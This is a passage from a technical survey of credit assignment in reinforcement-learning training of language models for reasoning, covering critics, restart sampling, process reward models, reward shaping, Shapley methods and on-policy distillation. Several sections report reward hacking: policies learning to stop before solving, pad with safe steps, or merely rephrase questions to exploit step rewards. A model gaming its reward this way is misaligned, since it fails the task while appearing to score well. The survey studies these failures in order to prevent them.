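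With $\gamma = 1$ and no reward before the end, the advantage of every step but the last is the difference between two measured success rates. In one problem, the model had to find $g(4)$ given $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$. It proposed finding $f(x)$ when $x = 4$, but the solution requires the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$. That step had an advantage of −0.6, and every later step had an advantage of zero, although the last one contained a second mistake.

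The estimates are unbiased but coarse. If the true value is 0.5, the standard error from nine continuations is 0.17, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.24. In another example, the model rewrote 2 as 14/7 and then combined two fractions. Both steps were routine, but the first scored −0.3 and the second +0.4, and differences of that size can arise by chance.

### What 256 continuations per prefix revealed

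Kazemnejad and colleagues checked both kinds of estimate by sampling 256 continuations from each prefix and treating their average reward as the ground truth. The standard error of this average is at most 0.03.

Most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success. In one chain, a single step supplied the key idea, and every continuation after it reached the right answer. This fits the earlier argument that few tokens in a rollout can have large advantages.

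PPO's critic scored well on the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in values. But a critic can achieve that mostly by learning which problems are easy. When it had to pick the best of five next steps sampled from the same prefix, the critic did little better than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of the chain, where the text is less like its earlier training data. The sampled estimates improved there because the outcome was nearly settled.

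VinePPO's estimates fell within 0.05 of the ground truth 70% to 90% of the time, while the critic's did so 65% of the time at best. An estimate from nine continuations must be a multiple of 1/9, and no multiple of 1/9 is within 0.05 of 0.5. So VinePPO could be this accurate only because most prefixes were already close to certain success or failure.

VinePPO had the highest test accuracy of the methods compared, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, for models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. It led on both the school problems of GSM8K and the harder MATH set, by a wider margin on MATH. It also had higher test accuracy at any given training accuracy, so it generalized better from the problems it learned to solve. For the larger model on MATH, each update took 583 seconds, compared with 312 for PPO, but VinePPO matched PPO's best score in 2.8 times fewer updates and about two-thirds of the time. With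 the smaller model, it did so in about a third of PPO's time. Using nine continuations worked better than using one or three and was faster overall.

These experiments limited responses to 1,024 tokens, and the number of tokens needed for restarts rises steeply with chain length. If a chain has $n$ equal steps and each continuation is as long as the rest of the original chain, VinePPO generates extra tokens equal to about $K(n+1)/2$ full chains per rollout. For 10 steps and $K = 9$, that is about 50 chains. With the same $K$, a 10,000-token chain with 200 steps would need about 900 chains, or 9 million extra tokens, per rollout. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) left VinePPO out of the long-chain experiments in *Segment Policy Optimization* for this reason.

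### Fewer restarts, or none

Guo and colleagues' own method, SPO, estimates values at fewer points. SPO-chain, the version for short chains, ends a segment after every five tokens that the model gave a low probability, since a nearly certain token can't have changed the chance of success much. It samples nine continuations at each boundary and gives each segment's advantage only to the low-probability tokens in it.

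A 1.1-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% on GSM8K with SPO-chain and 45.7% with GRPO. GRPO rose to 53.6% when it, like SPO-chain, updated only on low-probability tokens, so about 8 of the 11 points between the two methods could be gained without estimating any values. Segments with two low-probability tokens each did only slightly better than segments with five, while segments with 100 did much worse.

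For long chains, SPO-tree keeps the continuations so that training can use every segment. The model writes six versions of the first segment, six continuations of each, and six endings for each of those, which makes 216 complete chains. The value of a node is the average value of its children, and a segment's advantage is its value minus the average for its siblings. If all segments are equally long, generating the tree takes as many tokens as generating 86 separate chains.

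Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 this way, with a context of 2,000 and then 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 under different limits at test time:

| Limit at test time | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

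SPO-tree's lead nearly disappears when the model has enough tokens to finish. The training mainly taught the model to reach the same answers in fewer tokens, which is useful but doesn't mean it could solve many more problems.

TEMPO needs no extra sampling. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, noticed that the rollouts in a GRPO group already form a tree, because some of them begin with the same tokens. They estimate the value of a shared prefix as the average reward of the rollouts that pass through it, and add the change in value to GRPO's advantage:

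$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}.$$

In the counting problem, suppose rollouts B and D are identical until both reach 52. B then stops and fails, while D writes "Wait" and succeeds. The shared prefix has a value of 0.5. Two of the four rollouts succeed, so the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are also 0.5. D's "Wait" therefore gets an advantage of 2, D's later tokens get 1, and B's end marker gets −2.

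The correction is zero wherever no other rollout shares the prefix, and two rollouts rarely share a long prefix. Groups of seven rollouts had only about 7 to 11 branches. Where rollouts do branch, the old and new terms estimate the same advantage, so TEMPO mostly gives extra weight to the tokens where rollouts diverge.

With responses of at most 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% on MATH when trained with TEMPO, compared with 87.6% with GRPO. On the medical questions of MedQA, it scored 79.2% with TEMPO and 76.1% with GRPO. TEMPO reached GRPO's best score 1.4 times faster on MATH and 1.6 times faster on MedQA. The size of the gain is uncertain. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model on MATH, TEMPO led by 4.6 points in the main comparison, but by only 0.5 to 2 points in an experiment with different group sizes.

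*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, June 2026) scores existing text instead of sampling new text. It assumes that the training data include a reference solution as well as the answer. After each segment of the chain, it computes the probability the model would give to the reference answer if it stopped thinking there, and the probability it gives to the reference solution. The segment's share of the reward depends on how much these two probabilities rise. Scoring existing text is much faster than generating it because the model can process all the tokens at once.

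The estimate counts only success through the reference solution, so it is always too low. Ielanskyi and colleagues expect changes in the estimate to track changes in the true value when good solutions resemble each other, but warn that the results could be meaningless when a problem has several very different solutions. For example, a model that is counting the multiples of 3 or 5 by listing them might be about to succeed, yet give a low probability to a reference solution that subtracts the overlap.

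The next table compares the computation required. The multiples are calculated for $K = 9$, assuming continuations are as long as the rest of the original chain.

| Method | Source of the values | Extra tokens generated per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, VC-PPO, TPPO | A critic | None, but a second network to train |
| VinePPO, 10 steps | Nine restarts per step | About 50 times its length |
| SPO-chain, 3 segments | Nine restarts per segment | About 18 times its length |
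| SPO-tree | A planned tree of rollouts | None discarded |
| TEMPO | Prefixes that rollouts happen to share | None |
| RREDCoT | Probability of a reference solution | None, but extra text to score |

### Re-feeding the text does not restore the state

Restarting assumes that feeding a prefix back to the model returns it to the state it was in when it wrote that prefix. The resulting state is slightly different, because the model computes and stores intermediate results one token at a time when writing, but recomputes them in bulk when reading the prefix back. This causes rounding differences like those between samplers and trainers.

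Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on GSM8K problems. At tokens where the model had nearly chosen something else, he assigned credit by comparing how often continuations succeeded after the chosen token and after the runner-up. He ran the comparison three times with the same random seeds: twice from the stored state and once after re-feeding the text. In the main test, with four continuations per token, the two stored-state runs differed on whether the credit was positive, negative or zero in 15% of cases. The re-fed run differed from the first stored-state run in 34%. Across six configurations and three models, the rate of disagreement was 14 to 28 percentage points higher with re-feeding than between the stored-state runs.

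Most changes were from zero to a small credit or the reverse. Sign reversals rose only from 1.1% to 3.9% in the main test, and the errors averaged out to about zero. VinePPO-style training should therefore be largely unaffected, because it averages over many steps and rollouts. The problem is more serious for researchers who use such estimates to pick out "critical" tokens. The overlap in selected tokens (shared tokens divided by all tokens selected in either run) was 0.84 between the two stored-state runs but 0.68 after re-feeding. Larger samples help, since with 16 continuations the overlaps were 0.96 and 0.90.

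When Matteson switched to software whose rounding doesn't depend on how it groups the work, all three runs agreed exactly, which confirms that this dependence caused the differences. He tested one dataset and only tokens where the model was nearly undecided, so the rates don't apply to tokens in general. He also develops a tool for saving a model's exact state, but he first recommends a fix that someone else developed. The 15% may be his most useful result, because even an exact repeat often changes the estimated credit of a single token. A study that reports such credits therefore needs to show how much they vary between repeats.

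### Why GRPO remains common

VC-PPO, TPPO, VinePPO, SPO and TEMPO all beat GRPO on mathematics in their creators' experiments, but GRPO and its variants are still the usual choice. Ielanskyi and colleagues say GRPO is popular because it doesn't have to learn an advantage function at the same time as the policy, while Guo and colleagues attribute its popularity to its efficiency on long chains. Zhang says giving every token equal credit is a crude approximation, but one that works on shorter chains.

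The evidence for the alternatives is also weakest for long chains, where developers need it most. VinePPO and TEMPO used responses of at most 1,024 tokens, and SPO trained on at most 4,000. A developer with enough compute to generate the extra tokens for restarts could instead use it for more rollouts or more problems with GRPO, whose signal is already right on average. Guo and colleagues compared SPO with GRPO for equal training time, and SPO performed better, but no one has run that comparison for restarts on chains of 10,000 tokens or more. SPO's result with low-probability tokens also suggests that a small change to GRPO can provide much of the benefit.

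Critics avoid the need for extra tokens, but Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser need 112 gigabytes of memory. Until recently, there was little reason to use that much memory. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GRPO, which has no critic, scored about a point higher than PPO on average. With VC-PPO's fixes, Qwen2.5-32B reached 48.8% on AIME 2024, but *DAPO* reached 50% with the same base model and no critic, although the training data differed. SPPO's response-level critic needs less memory but doesn't evaluate each step separately.

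TPPO is the strongest argument so far for using critics again, since it beat GRPO by 6 to 7 points without generating any extra tokens. Wang and colleagues tested it on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and the results are only two months old.

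## Scoring individual steps and tokens

Critics and restarts estimate how likely the policy is to succeed from a given prefix. Other methods get scores from outside the policy, such as from a person who checks each line of a solution, a network that imitates such checks, or a stronger model that compares each token with its own predictions. These outside scores can separate good steps from bad ones even when the policy always fails and its own values are therefore all zero. But the scores are sometimes wrong, and a policy trained on them can learn to exploit the errors.

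### Labels from people and from continuations

A process reward model (PRM) scores individual reasoning steps, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished response. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people judge whether each step of a model's mathematical solutions was correct, and trained a PRM to predict those judgements. They then used the PRM to choose among finished solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives the improvement as about 8% over a model trained only on final answers.

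PRMs are good at choosing among several answers to a problem. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on the same human labels (PRM800K) and used it to pick one of 1,024 answers to each problem. Accuracy on MATH was 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for taking the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt.

Human labels are expensive, so several teams generate labels automatically. Zhang credits Math-Shepherd with the basic method, which is to sample several continuations after each step and label the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. VinePPO also samples continuations from intermediate steps, but Math-Shepherd uses the results to train a network that can then score new reasoning chains without this sampling.

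These labels are only loosely related to correctness. On an easy problem, a model may recover from a mistake in nearly every continuation, so the mistake gets the label "correct". A sound step on a hard problem may leave only a 5% chance of success, in which case eight continuations will all fail 66% of the time and the step will get the label "incorrect". Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) report in *Rewarding Progress* that, by late 2024, automatically labelled PRMs had gained only 1–2% over outcome rewards when used as a reward for reinforcement learning.

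### Correct steps and steps that make progress

Setlur and colleagues argue that a step's reward should measure progress, meaning the change in the chance of success, rather than correctness. Restating the question, for example, is correct but makes no progress. A clumsy or even wrong step can help a model reach the answer.

Progress also differs from value. In one of their examples, a search has to choose which of two partial solutions to extend. A step from the first lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and a step from the second raises it by 0.20. If those chances go from 0.60 to 0.55 and from 0.20 to 0.40, a score based on value ranks the first step higher, even though it made success less likely, because the score also reflects how promising the prefix was before the step.

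The measured progress depends on which policy continues the chain. Suppose a developer adds the policy's own step advantages, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, to the usual update:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi\,(Q^\pi + \alpha A^\pi)\big] = (1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi\, A^\pi\big].$$

The average update points in the same direction as before, because $Q^\pi$ and $A^\pi$ differ only by a baseline. VinePPO benefits from the policy's own advantages because it estimates them with less noise. To change the update's direction, Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a different policy $\mu$, which they call the prover, and score each step by $Q^\pi + \alpha A^\mu$.

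One simple prover samples $K$ continuations of a prefix from the policy and succeeds if any is correct, so its chance of success is the policy's pass@$K$ from that prefix. The table shows the progress three provers would measure for the same step.

| Prover | Policy's chance rises from 0.01 to 0.02 | From 0.1 to 0.2 | From 0.7 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
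| Best of 32 | 0.20 | 0.03 | almost 0 |

A prover's success rate doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones if the prover is so weak that it always fails or so strong that it always succeeds. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's values as rewards, the trained policies only rephrased the question, because a strong prover can solve the problem from a rephrasing as easily as from any other step. In their theory, a prover helps more when its advantages vary widely across the policy's possible steps, and less when they rank those steps in the opposite order from the policy's own advantages.

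Training Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH, using networks that predict a prover's advantages, gave accuracy more than 7% higher than outcome rewards alone. It needed about a sixth as many samples to match the outcome-trained model. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both sizes. Models trained this way also solved more problems when given up to 128 attempts, whereas outcome training left the 2-billion-parameter model worse than its fine-tuned starting point at 64 attempts or more.

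The sixfold saving overstates the practical gain, because training the advantage predictor also takes many rollouts. Prakash and Buvanesh found with two helper models that rewarding progress under a prover doesn't always help a policy that never succeeds to learn. A possible reason, based on Setlur and colleagues' theory, is that the helpers ranked the model's steps by how well the helpers themselves, rather than the model, could continue from them.

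### Collecting points with safe steps

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards in an episode, so rewarding every step can give a longer chain a higher total just because it has more steps.

In the counting problem, suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to a sound step and 0.1 to a wrong one, and each rollout's step scores are added up. Rollout A counts 33, 19 and 6 and combines them into 46, for a total of 3.6. Rollout B counts 33 and 19 and then answers 52, for a total of 1.9. If B first writes five correct but unnecessary remarks, such as "15 is a multiple of 3", its total rises to 6.4. B would then beat A even if the verifier added 1 to A's total for its correct answer.

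Cheng and colleagues describe a chain from their own training that has three steps of general thinking and six solution steps. The first mistake is at step 5.

| Step | PRM score | Sum of scores from here to the end | Cheng and colleagues' alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
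| 5 (first mistake) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The PRM's scores are reasonable, since it gives negative scores to the incorrect steps, but adding them up creates a problem. The scores for the whole chain total 2.54, but those for the three thinking steps alone would total 2.71, so the policy gets a higher reward by stopping before it attempts a solution. Cheng and colleagues observed this behaviour, along with responses of only one step or none.

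### Taking the minimum

Their remedy, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum, which is also how developers usually combine PRM scores when choosing among finished answers. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the return for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le w,\\ 0 & t > w.\end{cases}$$

The padded version of rollout B now earns 0.1, however many safe remarks it contains, and rollout A earns 0.9. In practice, PURE weights each score in proportion to $e^{-r_i/T}$, so the lowest scores get most of the weight, and then sums the weighted scores as usual. With $T = 1$ (last column of the table), every step of the failed chain becomes less likely, and the first mistake gets the largest penalty.

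Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Training collapsed almost immediately when they summed the PRM's scores. When they used the minimum score instead, training on PRM rewards alone needed about 30% as many steps to match training on verifier rewards. The best model, trained on PRM scores with a 10% proportion of verifier rewards added, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

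Adding a step can never raise the minimum step score, so a response consisting of one safe remark scores as well as a complete, correct solution. A verifier fails any response without an answer, which may partly explain why a few verifier rewards helped so much.

### Shaping that preserves the best policy

An older solution keeps the sum but restricts which step rewards a developer can add. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied rewards of the form

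$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ is any function of the state. They proved that adding $F$ to the original reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The reason is easy to see when $\gamma = 1$ and the potential is zero after the last token. The intermediate potentials cancel, so a chain earns $R - \Phi(x)$ in total, and $\Phi(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt.

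Suppose the potential is an estimate of the chance of success and starts at 0.5. Safe remarks leave it at 0.5, so they earn nothing. If a remark wrongly raises the estimate to 0.8, it earns 0.3, but the rewards for later steps then total 0.3 less. The total reward for the chain is −0.5 if the answer is wrong and +0.5 if it is correct, whatever the steps in between.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to divide a reward model's score among the tokens of a response. Each token's share depends on its attention weight in the reward model's last layer. The paper's proof treats the final score as part of the potential, although the score depends on tokens not yet written. The conclusion still holds for the version that only redistributes the score, because the shares add up to the original score for every response.

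Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove a related result for rewards that come from another policy in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. A policy that maximises the sum of any policy's advantages also maximises the original reward, because the two differ only by a constant. Maximising the sum of action values does not guarantee this. In their counterexample, the resulting policy falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the maximum reward.

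Summing values across steps can mislead the policy. Suppose one route through a problem ends in a reward of 1, but a helper model would almost always go wrong on it, so the values after its four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1. Another route ends in a partial reward of 0.6, and its value is 0.6 after each of its four steps. The values sum to 1.3 on the first route and 2.4 on the second, so the policy learns the worse route.

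Under safe shaping with $\gamma = 1$, the return from step $t$ onward is $R - \Phi(s_t)$, so the potential only acts as a baseline. It can reduce noise, as a critic does at $\lambda = 1$, but it can't change the average update. Setlur and colleagues do change the average update, because they credit each step only with its own progress under the prover and leave out the later progress that would cancel it. As a result, their method can reinforce good steps more strongly than the outcome reward would, but Jia and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover it.

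### Why DeepSeek rejected step rewards

DeepSeek-AI tried PRMs while developing R1 and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a policy will inevitably learn to exploit a PRM, and retraining the PRM to keep up takes resources and complicates the process. DeepSeek-AI found PRMs good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. It added that its failures didn't prove that PRMs can't work.

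PURE, published three months later, answers part of the third objection, but only for models of up to 7 billion parameters and with some help from a verifier. The second objection has become harder to answer as reasoning chains have grown longer, because a model that writes "Wait" and reverses itself produces many steps that are wrong when read alone but harmless in context.

Developers have since adopted other kinds of detailed feedback, such as graders' judgments of how Inkling 2 Small approached problems. DeepSeek itself now uses feedback on individual tokens. According to Lambert, DeepSeek V4 learned partly from the token probabilities of specialist teacher models, which avoids the need to define steps or label them as correct.

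### Step rewards learned from outcomes

A developer can also try to obtain step rewards from outcome labels alone. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a language model $\pi_\phi$ as a reward model. The score for a whole response is $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, and training makes this score predict whether the answer is correct. The score splits into one term per token. *AgentRM* (2025) writes the reward for each step as

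$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = q_t - q_{t-1},$$

where $q_t$ is the value the reward model implicitly assigns to the chain after step $t$. A token that $\pi_\phi$ makes twice as likely as the reference model does earns $0.69\beta$. This is the log-ratio that serves as an advantage under a KL penalty, applied to a separate reward model and not to the policy.

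The original experiments used 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, and measured how well the reward models picked the best of several answers. Adding step labels to the training brought no further improvement. This result is encouraging for outcome labels, but picking among finished answers is a weak test of the scores for single steps because it depends mainly on the total score.

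PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) uses these rewards for reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it combines the token rewards with the outcome reward and subtracts a leave-one-out baseline. It also keeps training the reward model on the verifier's results for new rollouts, which makes the policy less likely to drift into text that the reward model scores inaccurately.

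*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that implicit token rewards can fit the training data as well as an explicit process reward model but often generalise poorly. One likely reason is that an outcome label constrains only the total score. If a two-step chain should score 0.2, the steps could be worth 0.1 each, or 0.9 and −0.7. Identifying the correct split requires other chains that share one of the steps.

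### When outcome labels are enough

Jia and colleagues examine how much information is lost when a dataset records only the total reward for each chain. They use a simple conversion. Fit a function that gives every step a reward, choosing it so that the rewards in each chain add up to the recorded total. Then use the fitted rewards to train a policy by any method that needs rewards for steps. With $N$ recorded chains of $H$ steps each, the error in the estimated performance of a policy $\pi$ is at most of the order

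$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often $\pi$ reaches a pair to how often the data-collecting policy did. Methods that learn from true step rewards also depend on $C$. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome labels are statistically no worse than step rewards, apart from factors polynomial in $H$, and that any practical gap probably comes from the algorithms.

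Errors in the fitted step rewards can't cancel each other out in every chain's total. Suppose many recorded chains pass through the same state, with different routes in and out. If the function overrates one of the routes in, the totals will be wrong for some combinations of routes, and the fit will correct the error.

Text lacks the shared states this argument relies on, because two chains never have the same prefix again once they diverge. In their analysis of preference training, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when tokens are the actions, the coverage coefficient essentially becomes the ratio for the whole chain, since the last state contains everything before it. If the new policy is twice as likely to make each of 20 particular choices, $C$ is about a million, and the bound requires about a million times as many chains as at $C = 1$.

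Their theorem therefore supports outcome rewards more strongly in robotics or games, where states recur, than in language. A network treats similar prefixes alike, so the real situation is probably much better than the worst case, but the theorem doesn't establish this. It also assumes a fixed dataset, and Jia and colleagues leave learning from fresh rollouts to future work.

### Dividing the reward by Shapley value

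Zhang describes a method called SCAR that uses the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, to divide a reward among the segments of a chain. A segment's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the reward when the segments are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. The shares add up to the total reward, and segments that contribute equally get equal shares. A segment that never contributes gets nothing, so padding a chain with useless steps earns no extra credit.

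Suppose a solution needs step 1 and at least one of steps 2 and 3, which do the same job in different ways. The three steps can be added in six orders. Step 1 completes the solution in four of them, and steps 2 and 3 do so in one each, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Removing one step at a time would instead give steps 2 and 3 zero credit, because removing either alone changes nothing, although the solution fails if both are removed. The advantages differ from both of these scores because they depend on the order in which the model wrote the steps. If step 2 came before step 3, the chance of success was already 1 when the model wrote step 3, so step 3 gets no credit.

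The number of possible subsets doubles with every segment and exceeds a million at 20 segments, so SCAR estimates the values from samples. A deeper difficulty is that steps in an argument refer to earlier ones. If the second step is removed, the remaining chain may be text that the policy would never write, and its success rate is then weak evidence of how the step worked in the original chain.

*SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to sequences by inserting and reordering steps to form alternative chains. It also uses steps with zero credit to identify what the model could omit. Across seven benchmarks, it reports accuracy gains of up to 11.6% and token reductions of up to 18.1%, and it outperforms GRPO, DAPO, VinePPO and SPO. These figures are maximums, so the typical improvement is smaller. The token reduction is the more distinctive result, since an outcome reward without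 a length penalty doesn't reward a model for dropping a harmless step.

### A teacher's probabilities as feedback

On-policy distillation gets a score for every token from a teacher model. The student writes a rollout, the teacher reads it, and at each position training compares the probabilities that the two models gave to the next token. In one version, the log-ratio takes the place of the advantage:

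$$\hat A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Training raises the student's probability for a token when the teacher assigns that token a higher probability than the student does. Another version uses the whole vocabulary and minimises the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution $q$ to the student's distribution $p$. Its gradient with respect to the student's token scores is $p - q$, so each update moves the scores in the direction $q - p$. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student gives it 50%, $q - p$ is +0.1 for that token, so the update raises its score.

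A 10,000-token rollout thus yields 10,000 comparisons, which are informative even if every rollout on the problem fails. The student also gets guidance on its own mistakes, which it wouldn't get from copying the teacher's solutions. The teacher only has to score text, not generate it, but scoring long chains with a large teacher still takes considerable computation and memory.

Lambert traces the current use of on-policy distillation in large models to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which introduced the multi-teacher version. Developers first train a shared model by supervised fine-tuning. They then turn it into several specialists, for example in mathematics or coding, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The specialists then teach a single student. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models as others trained with the method.

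In this arrangement, the teacher's probabilities may carry some information about credit. If a specialist had reached the best policy under a KL penalty, the log-ratio between its probabilities and those of the model it started from would be an exact advantage for that objective. Real specialists have not reached that optimum, and fine-tuning also changed their style, so the ratio reflects both which tokens help and which ones the specialist merely tends to write. Reinforcement learning still relied on final rewards to discover the useful behaviour that distillation passes on.

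### What a teacher's preference leaves out

A teacher's preference for a token doesn't show that the token makes the student more likely to succeed. In the two-strategy example, suppose a stronger teacher can carry out both strategies and picks B 70% of the time because B is shorter. The log-ratios are −0.51 for A and +0.34 for B, but the student's true advantages are +0.3 and −0.3. Following the teacher will lower the student's success rate until the student has learned to carry out B.

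A token can also get a large score when it has little effect on the answer. If the student writes "So" with probability 0.9 and the teacher would almost always write "Thus", "So" gets a large negative score, although either word would lead to the same answer. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) cites evidence that teachers can reinforce incorrect reasoning chains and suppress valid ones, and that even a stronger teacher may not help if it reasons very differently from the student.

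Self-distillation avoids the mismatch between two models by using the policy as its own teacher. Developers add privileged information $c$ to the teacher's prompt, such as the correct answer, a reference solution or feedback on the attempt. The teacher's distribution is $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})$, and training moves the policy without $c$ towards it. Developers hope that having $c$ in the prompt will make the model give higher probability to tokens that lead to the correct answer.

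He and colleagues tested that hope by giving the model opposite verdicts on the same text. They took 400 responses to 100 mathematics problems and rescored each one, unchanged, under two prompts. One prompt told the model that the solution was correct and brilliant, and the other that it was wrong and terrible. They then measured how each verdict changed the log-probability of every token.

If a model took proper account of the verdict, the two changes would have opposite signs. The ordinary probability of a token is a weighted average of its probability among successful continuations and its probability among failed ones:

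$$\pi(a \mid s) = V(s)\Pr(a \mid s, R=1) + \big(1-V(s)\big)\Pr(a \mid s, R=0).$$

One of the two probabilities must therefore be at or above the average and the other at or below it. In the two-strategy example, learning that the answer is correct should raise the log-probability of A by 0.47, and learning that the answer is wrong should lower it by 0.92.

He et al. found the opposite pattern. More than 82% of tokens hardly changed under either verdict. Of the 8–10% that changed noticeably under both, 91–96% moved in the same direction. Across the whole vocabulary, about 58% of the combined training signal was identical for the two verdicts. GRPO has no such overlap, because correct and wrong answers push the same tokens in opposite directions.

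The largest changes were on words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", and the smallest were on digits and mathematical symbols. The changes came mostly from the presence of an extra prompt. The main prompts were deliberately extreme, but He and colleagues reached the same conclusions with three milder or more realistic pairs, including correct and incorrect reference solutions. Their result undermines the idea that each token's shift indicates its credit. It doesn't rule out that self-distillation helps in other ways, and the part of the signal that differs between the verdicts may still be useful.

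Their own method, CSCR (Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation), uses the shifts only to determine which tokens should count less. A token's sensitivity is the larger of its two shifts, ignoring the sign. CSCR reduces the credit of highly sensitive tokens exponentially, then rescales all the tokens so that the total credit stays the same. Only the verifier determines whether the credit is positive or negative. CSCR beat GRPO on long mathematical reasoning after the same number of updates, but each update also required scoring every rollout under two extra prompts. Moderate reductions worked best, and stronger ones made training unstable.

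CSCR takes credit away from words like "Wait" and "Therefore", while the high-entropy method of Wang, Yu and colleagues concentrates training on much the same kind of word. Both methods beat giving every token equal credit, so better benchmark scores are weak evidence that a method has identified the tokens that matter. A more direct test would compare the assigned credit with success rates measured from many continuations, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did for PPO's critic.

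## Credit across many turns of tool use

A model can use tools to run programs, search websites or edit files. Training computes updates only for the model's own tokens, but the tools' responses also affect the outcome. Zhang describes how this complicates credit assignment. For example, an API call may time out, or a web page may change between visits. Much of the environment is also hidden from the model, which sees the results of its database queries but not the database itself.

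Restarting from a saved prefix is harder too, because it also means restoring the agent's files, browser session and running programs to their earlier state. Resetting such an environment can take seconds to minutes, and some actions, such as posting to a public website, can't be undone. The length of a run depends heavily on the task. Zhang gives typical lengths of 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for simple simulated households and shops, and up to a million for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks.

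### Turns as decisions

A turn-level decision process treats each complete model output as one action. In the notation of *Self-Credit* (2026), the state $s_n$ is the question plus all earlier reasoning, actions and observations. The model writes some reasoning and an action $a_n$, such as a search query, and the environment returns an observation. The next state $s_{n+1}$ adds all three to $s_n$. The reward is 1 or 0, given after the final answer.

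In a plain reasoning chain, a token's advantage equals the change in value when it joins the prefix. That no longer holds across a turn, because the environment's response also changes the value:

$$V(s_{n+1}) - V(s_n) = \underbrace{A(s_n, a_n)}_{\text{the choice}} + \underbrace{V(s_{n+1}) - Q(s_n, a_n)}_{\text{luck in the response}}.$$

Suppose an agent with a 0.5 chance of success queries a database. With probability 0.8, the query returns the record it needs and the agent's chance of success rises to 0.8. Otherwise, the query times out and the chance falls to 0.3. The action value is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.7$, so the query has an advantage of +0.2. But if the query times out, a method that scores it by the change in value would give it −0.2, penalising a good decision.

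The model's own sampling is the only source of randomness between the tokens of a single output, so the advantages of those tokens add up exactly to the advantage of the turn. Credit can therefore be assigned to turns and, within each turn, to tokens. *VETTA* (2026) assigns both kinds of credit with one critic that has separate outputs for turns and tokens. It gives each token the advantage of its turn plus a correction that compares that token with the rest of the output.

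The final reward alone gives little information about either question. The limit on the size of token advantages also applies to turns, so with 100 turns the root-mean-square advantage is at most 0.05. Detecting an advantage of that size takes about 400 samples, compared with 40 for a typical turn in a run of ten. Random responses account for some of the variation in the reward, which lowers the limit further. Such noise may cause the "echo trap", a failure cited by Zhang in which agents trained on the final reward settle into repeating the same actions.

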